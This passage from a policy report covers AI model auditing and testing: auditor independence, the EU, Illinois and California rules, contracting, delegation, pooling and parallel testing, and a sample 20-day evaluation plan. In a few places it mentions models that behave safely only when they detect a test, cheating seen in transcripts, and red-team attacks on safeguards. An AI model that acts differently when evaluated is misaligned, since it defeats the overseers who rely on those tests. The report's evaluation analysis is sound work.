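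Real auditors are not independent in this way, and they may refuse to reveal their views in advance. A company may also want a strict auditor, because investors and insurers would probably trust a clean report from METR more than one from an unknown firm, and SB 813 allows courts to give little weight to a weak audit. The original bill might have encouraged companies to shop around, because they benefit from any certificate that protects them from liability, and the easiest one to get is usually the cheapest.

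The best evidence on private auditors comes from outside AI. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In the test group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. Remeasuring the smoke from a chimney is also easier than rechecking a judgement about an AI company's internal controls. Still, the experiment shows that private auditors can be honest when the companies they judge don't control their income.

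None of the American statutes separates auditors from their clients in this way. SB 315 lets the developer choose the auditor, while California's SB 813 and AB 1405 leave the choice to whoever wants an audit. All three let the client pay the auditor. SB 315 and SB 813 prohibit payment that depends on the result, and AB 1405 allows "reasonable compensation" under a general duty of independence. An auditor can still lose the client's future business over a harsh report. Of the three, only SB 813 addresses how much an audit counts in court. SB 315 doesn't protect a company with a clean audit from lawsuits under other laws, and it doesn't let private citizens sue for breaches of its own rules.

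In the EU, companies that sign the Code also find their own evaluators for ordinary testing. The exception is when the Commission appoints experts under Article 92. The critics are therefore right about most of the laws passed so far. But their objection is to the way companies hire auditors, and a government could fix that without doing all the audits itself. It would have to choose the auditors or regularly recheck their work, not just license them.

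Assigning auditors has drawbacks too. A regulator might send a biology specialist to examine network security, or an auditor that also works for the company's main competitor. The Commission's rules address this by letting the company object, but they don't give it the final say. A regulator also needs enough expertise to choose well, so licensing or assigning auditors would reduce the government's workload, but it would still need specialists.

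### The instruments compared

The table leaves out the two federal proposals because neither is law.

| Instrument | What it requires | Who tests or audits | Access | Who receives the findings | After a bad result | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Outside tests of the most advanced models, with two exceptions, for companies that sign | Qualified evaluators that the company finds | "Adequate", which can include activations and gradients | AI Office, with a summary for the public | Company judges the risk first, and the Commission can enforce the AI Act | Published July 2025, Commission enforcement of the Act since August 2026 |
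| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Cooperation if the AI Office decides to test a model | AI Office or experts whom the Commission appoints | Up to everything employees have, including weights | Commission | Possible fines or an urgent ban from the market | Since August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit of large developers' compliance, no model test | Independent third party that the developer hires | Necessary documents, no stated right to the model | Developer, with redacted copies for the state and public | State can sue over violations, for up to $1 million and then $3 million | From January 2028 |
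| California SB 53 | Disclosure by large developers | Nobody outside the company has to | No right of access | Public and state officials | No automatic penalty | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure by large developers | Nobody outside the company has to | No right of access | Public and state officials | No automatic penalty | From January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Nothing from developers, who may hire a designated organization | Organization that the state designates and the client chooses | No right of access | No duty to publish | Court may consider the audit | State criteria due by January 2028 |
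| California AB 1405 | Registration of people who audit compliance with state law | Registered auditor that the client chooses | No right of access, but the report must state gaps | Client | No penalty for the client under this law | From January 2029 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge by six companies on controls, auditors and board committees | External auditor | No legal right of access | No legal duty to publish | No legal penalty | Since September 2026 |

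## Ways to divide the work between governments and outside evaluators

Most of these laws leave AI companies to find their own evaluators, so they don't settle which tests a government should run itself. Governments and evaluators have tried or proposed several ways to divide the work. In contracting, a government hires a company to build or run a test. In delegation, an outside body assesses the model and officials decide what to do. In pooling, institutes share methods, results or money. In parallel testing, several bodies test the same model separately. A government can combine all four.

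### Which tests suit which tester

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, recommends that governments choose who develops a test in two steps. They first identify the organizations with the expertise, security clearances, model access and money for the job, then favor those that would be quickest and have the least to gain from a reassuring result. If the chosen developer has a conflict of interest, they should consider whether and how soon the government could detect a faulty test. A company could therefore still write a test that others can easily check.

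They apply these criteria to three examples. Testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may require classified information and deep access, so they assign it to government institutes. Testing whether a model helps a novice use public information requires biologists but probably no secret information, so they would fund several third parties and perhaps also require companies to develop tests. They would do the same for black-box tests of cyber misuse, because many experts work outside government and most of the information is unclassified.

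Executive Order 14409 instead gives cyber tests to the NSA and other agencies. Private firms can look for working exploits, and the NSA can judge how much those exploits would help a hostile state. It is therefore better to divide the work within each risk area than to give whole areas to either governments or outside evaluators.

The criteria cover who develops a test, not who runs it. But Thurnherr and colleagues point out that an evaluator may need to know a lot about how a test was developed in order to interpret the result. A government that gets a test from someone else still needs staff who understand it.

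### Contracting and the DualChem benchmark

In February 2025, the American institute began a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI. Scale AI said developers would be able to test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world. It argued that this would save governments from building their own testing infrastructure, which it called "costly and time-consuming". Scale AI had a commercial interest in that argument. Sharing was optional, so a developer could withhold a bad result.

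The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, came out 20 months later, on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that experts selected and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. The questions cover realistic problems with both good and bad uses, such as a procedure that could make either a useful material or a dangerous one, rather than openly harmful requests. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, says CAISSI and other government experts also helped define the benchmark's scope and question categories.

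Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half of the questions correctly. The best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error around a score of 50% is about 4 percentage points, so the gap between the best score and the typical one is unlikely to be due to chance. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was differed significantly from the experts' ratings. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Sehwag found that they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though she had expected them to.

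This suggests that teaching models to recognize dangerous chemistry would not be enough, because they often answer anyway. But answering is often right, since many people who ask such questions are doing legitimate work. Scores on questions also measure only indirectly how much a model helps a novice. An experiment comparing novices working with and without the model would measure this better.

DualChem gives CAISSI a test that its few dozen staff would have struggled to write alone. Scale kept the questions private, so models are less likely to have trained on them. But the test will become less useful over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information. If each replacement also takes 20 months, contracting will add capacity too slowly.

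CAISI's partnership with Scale is a research and development agreement, under which American law lets an agency contribute staff and equipment but not pay its partner. CAISI may therefore have less control over the schedule than a paying customer would. Scale's independence is also open to question, because Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of the company in June 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would rule out an evaluator with such an owner.

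Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. That makes CAISI responsible for any decision based on a bad test question. Outsiders can't see the questions, so CAISI can only meet that responsibility if its own chemists check them.

### Delegation to federal research centers

The Federation of American Scientists wants existing federally funded research centers to do the testing under Executive Order 14409. Its paper *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) gives the details and names four candidate centers, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The agencies would still write the classified benchmark. When a developer volunteered a model, the Department of War would assign a center to test it in an isolated environment. For each standard, the center would report either whether the model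 exceeded the threshold or that the result was undetermined. The NSA director would then decide whether the order covers the model. Allowing "undetermined" is sensible because testers who must answer yes or no within weeks will sometimes have to guess.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the centers could do 15–30 evaluations a year at first. This would take 38–58 staff-years and cost $30–75 million in the first year, then $20–50 million a year. The later costs come to about $1.3–1.7 million per evaluation, if the low figure pays for 15 evaluations and the high figure for 30. These are rough guesses, but even 15 evaluations a year would cover every record-setting model at the recent pace, though probably only for cyber risks. The centers already exist, so they could start sooner than a new laboratory.

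Developers don't fund the centers, which removes one conflict of interest. But the Department of War sponsors all four, and it includes the NSA, so a center that criticized the NSA's benchmark would be criticizing part of its sponsor. The proposal also asks the centers only to apply the benchmark, so they couldn't correct a threshold that was too high. Asking them to review the threshold too would take little extra work.

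The Federation's model is FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors write a security report and agency officials decide whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP shows that dividing the work this way is practical, but it is weaker evidence that assessors can be independent, because cloud companies normally hire and pay them.

Delegation also needs a sponsor that supervises the work without taking it over. According to the FAS proposal for a laboratory at the Commerce Department, the Energy Department tightened oversight of its research centers after concerns about how it managed them, and then faced complaints of micromanagement. In AI testing, the NSA would want every center to apply the benchmark the same way, while the testers would need freedom to try new elicitation methods.

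If a dangerous model got through, the center would be responsible for the test and the NSA director for the decision. A written report would help investigators determine which was at fault, but only people with clearances could read it. Singapore has chosen a looser arrangement. Its programme recognizes firms for their skill in technical testing and can connect them with customers, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*. Accreditation applies to the firm rather than to each result, so customers still have to judge the results themselves.

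### How delegation failed in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs but has never had enough engineers to check every part. It therefore authorizes companies such as Boeing to have some of their own employees check designs on its behalf. These employees do much of the routine work, while the FAA can keep the most important checks. Flying became much safer during the decades when the agency relied on delegation, so the practice can work.

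It failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA did not fully understand the change. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had known of safety concerns and not passed them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of such employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging, so the problem extended beyond Boeing's employees. Congress then required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and made companies liable to fines for interfering with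 them.

Taking work back from Boeing didn't prevent every failure either. From 2019, FAA staff issued the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new one in flight because bolts were missing behind the cabin wall, where an inspector couldn't see the problem once the aircraft was finished. Supporters of embedded evaluators argue that testing only finished AI models can miss problems in the same way.

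Staff at the research centers that the Federation proposes would be more independent than Boeing's employees, because they would not work for the developer. But they could still miss a change that the developer makes to a model after testing. The developer should have to tell both the center and the officials who rely on the center's report about any such change, and the center should repeat the tests that the change might affect.

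The FAA had legal powers, detailed standards and many engineers, and still lost track of an important system. CAISI has far fewer experts and can't compel a company to cooperate. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy, recommended in *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* that the federal government build its own capacity to evaluate AI as a backstop for independent auditors. This is good advice whenever a government delegates testing, because a government that does no testing of its own will find it hard to recognize a bad test.

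A government can keep that capacity by doing some of the delegated work itself. In September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA staff issuing them in the other weeks. For AI, a government could repeat a few tests chosen at random. Suppose an outside center made serious mistakes in three of its 30 evaluations in a year. If CAISI repeated six, it would have about a 50% chance of picking at least one of those three. Those odds would make carelessness risky for the center, but the checks wouldn't catch every mistake in time.

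### Pooling methods, results and money

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mainly share evaluation methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agreed methods should make results from different institutes easier to compare. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold hazardous datasets and details of jailbreaks. The recommendation is sensible, but it means institutes need private agreements to share some of their most useful material.

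Agencies within one government can also share testing methods. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes an agreement under which CAISI gives tools and guidance to the General Services Administration, which runs a platform where federal agencies try out AI models. CAISI's few specialists can then help other agencies test models for their own work without running every test themselves.

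The British and American institutes have also published joint assessments of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in late 2024, and of Kimi K3, in July 2026. Each institute can draw on the other's specialists, and neither has to build every test. But they have to agree on security rules, model versions and the wording of the report. A joint report should also state who ran each test, or each institute could blame the other for a mistake.

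Pooling can also include money and evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies and choose the auditor for each job. Companies could then no longer shop around for a lenient auditor, which the American laws on licensed verification organizations still allow. But paying the fees would be voluntary, so a company that expected a strict auditor could stay out. Congress would have to make joining compulsory, or valuable enough that large developers would not refuse. The clearinghouse would also have to be accountable for its choice of auditor, and the auditor for its findings.

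*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, another Federation proposal, calls on Congress to require developers to report their test results on dual-use capabilities to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau would sort the reports and pass them on, giving defenders more time to prepare. This would make each test useful to more people, though it wouldn't add any testers.

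One argument for a central body is that it reduces the number of agreements needed. Six developers and eight evaluators would need 48 agreements if each pair signed its own, but only 14 if each organization signed one with the central body. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same reasoning to propose a consortium of developers and third-party evaluators. Developers would probably share information more readily as members, but they would also gain some influence over the organizations that test them.

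### Parallel testing

GPT-6 Astra went through a government review and a separate test by SecureBio. The government's results aren't public, so outsiders can't use them to check SecureBio's findings. CBS News reported that Sam Altman said working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important.

Even if all the results were published, many of these tests could not be used to check one another, because they measure different things. METR, for example, tests a model's autonomy, while SecureBio tests its knowledge of biology. The 2025 work on Anthropic's classifiers was closer to parallel testing, because the British and American institutes both attacked the same safeguards.

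A second tester is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each tester has a 30% chance of missing a certain danger. If their mistakes are independent, two testers both miss it 9% of the time, and three testers all miss it about 3% of the time. Now suppose that 10 of those 30 percentage points come from a cause they share, such as a model that behaves safely whenever it detects a test. Two testers then both miss the danger about 14% of the time and three all miss it about 11% of the time, and adding more testers can't bring the figure below 10%.

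Sharing scaffolding and questions can weaken parallel testing, because a fault in either will affect the results of every institute that uses them. Institutes can safely share the tools that run a test and record the results, but at least one should write its own questions and do its own elicitation.

Parallel testing has other drawbacks. The developer has to support several teams, and more people get access to a sensitive model. More tests also produce more false alarms. Each evaluator is responsible for its own result, but when two disagree, someone has to decide which one to believe. If nobody is assigned to decide, the developer can quote the more reassuring report.

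### An example with 20 business days

In the following illustrative plan, a developer needs outside tests in four areas before launch and gives each evaluator one 20-day period. All the figures are assumptions, and the organizations haven't agreed to the plan.

| Test | Lead tester | Reason for the choice | What it shares | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | CAISSI with the NSA | Classified knowledge of likely targets | Unclassified tasks and the design of the isolated network | UK AISI repeats some unclassified tasks |
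| Biology | SecureBio | Expertise in virology, little need for secrets | Topics on which the model gives dangerous help | METR repeats some questions with its own scaffolding |
| Loss of control | METR | Experience with long tasks, no payment from the developer | Scaffolding and a list of faulty tasks | SecureBio reads a sample of transcripts |
| Safeguards | UK AISI | Record of finding flaws in safeguards | Jailbreaks, with CAISSI and the developer only | CAISSI attacks the same safeguards |

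Each team spends two days setting up, ten testing an early version of the model and three repeating the most important tests on the final version. It then spends three days rechecking another team's work and two writing its report. The developer contributes its own test results and answers a common set of questions about the model, since it knows the training best. It also fixes problems as the teams find them.

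Two days is enough for setup only because the teams share scaffolding and agree on access terms in advance. If each team needed five days to build its own tools, it would have no time for a second check. SecureBio should tell UK AISI by about the eighth day which biology topics are dangerous, so that UK AISI can focus its attacks on the safeguards for those topics.

The teams have to duplicate some work. Each must check that its own network is isolated, read its own transcripts and reach its own conclusions. Teams also duplicate work deliberately when they check each other's, but some of these checks are stronger than others. SecureBio could notice cheating in METR's transcripts, but it probably couldn't judge whether METR chose the right tasks.

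Suppose that SecureBio drops out. It would have spent 17 days on biology, not counting its second check. If the other three teams give up their second checks, they free nine days in total. That would be enough time to run SecureBio's existing questions, provided it had shared them in advance, but not to write new ones or study the model's mistakes closely. Losing one tester would almost halve the work on biology and remove the second check in all four areas.

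Losing CAISSI would cause a different problem, and it could easily happen. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the center had lost staff and had no permanent leader in November. UK AISI could take over the unclassified cyber tasks if it spent less time on safeguards. But if the NSA couldn't continue without CAISSI, the developer would have to launch without knowing whether the model would help a hostile state attack the most sensitive American targets. The remaining testers should state this gap in their reports, so nobody mistakes the unclassified tasks for a full cyber test.

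According to UK AISI's summary, the French institute advises starting with the decision a test will inform and asking which results would change it. If the developer in this example already plans to treat the model as dangerous in biology and use its strictest safeguards, a partial biology test may not change that decision. The three remaining teams should then spend their nine spare days attacking those safeguards. But if the developer plans to launch with weaker safeguards because it believes the model knows little virology, the launch depends on the biology test and should wait until someone qualified can do it.
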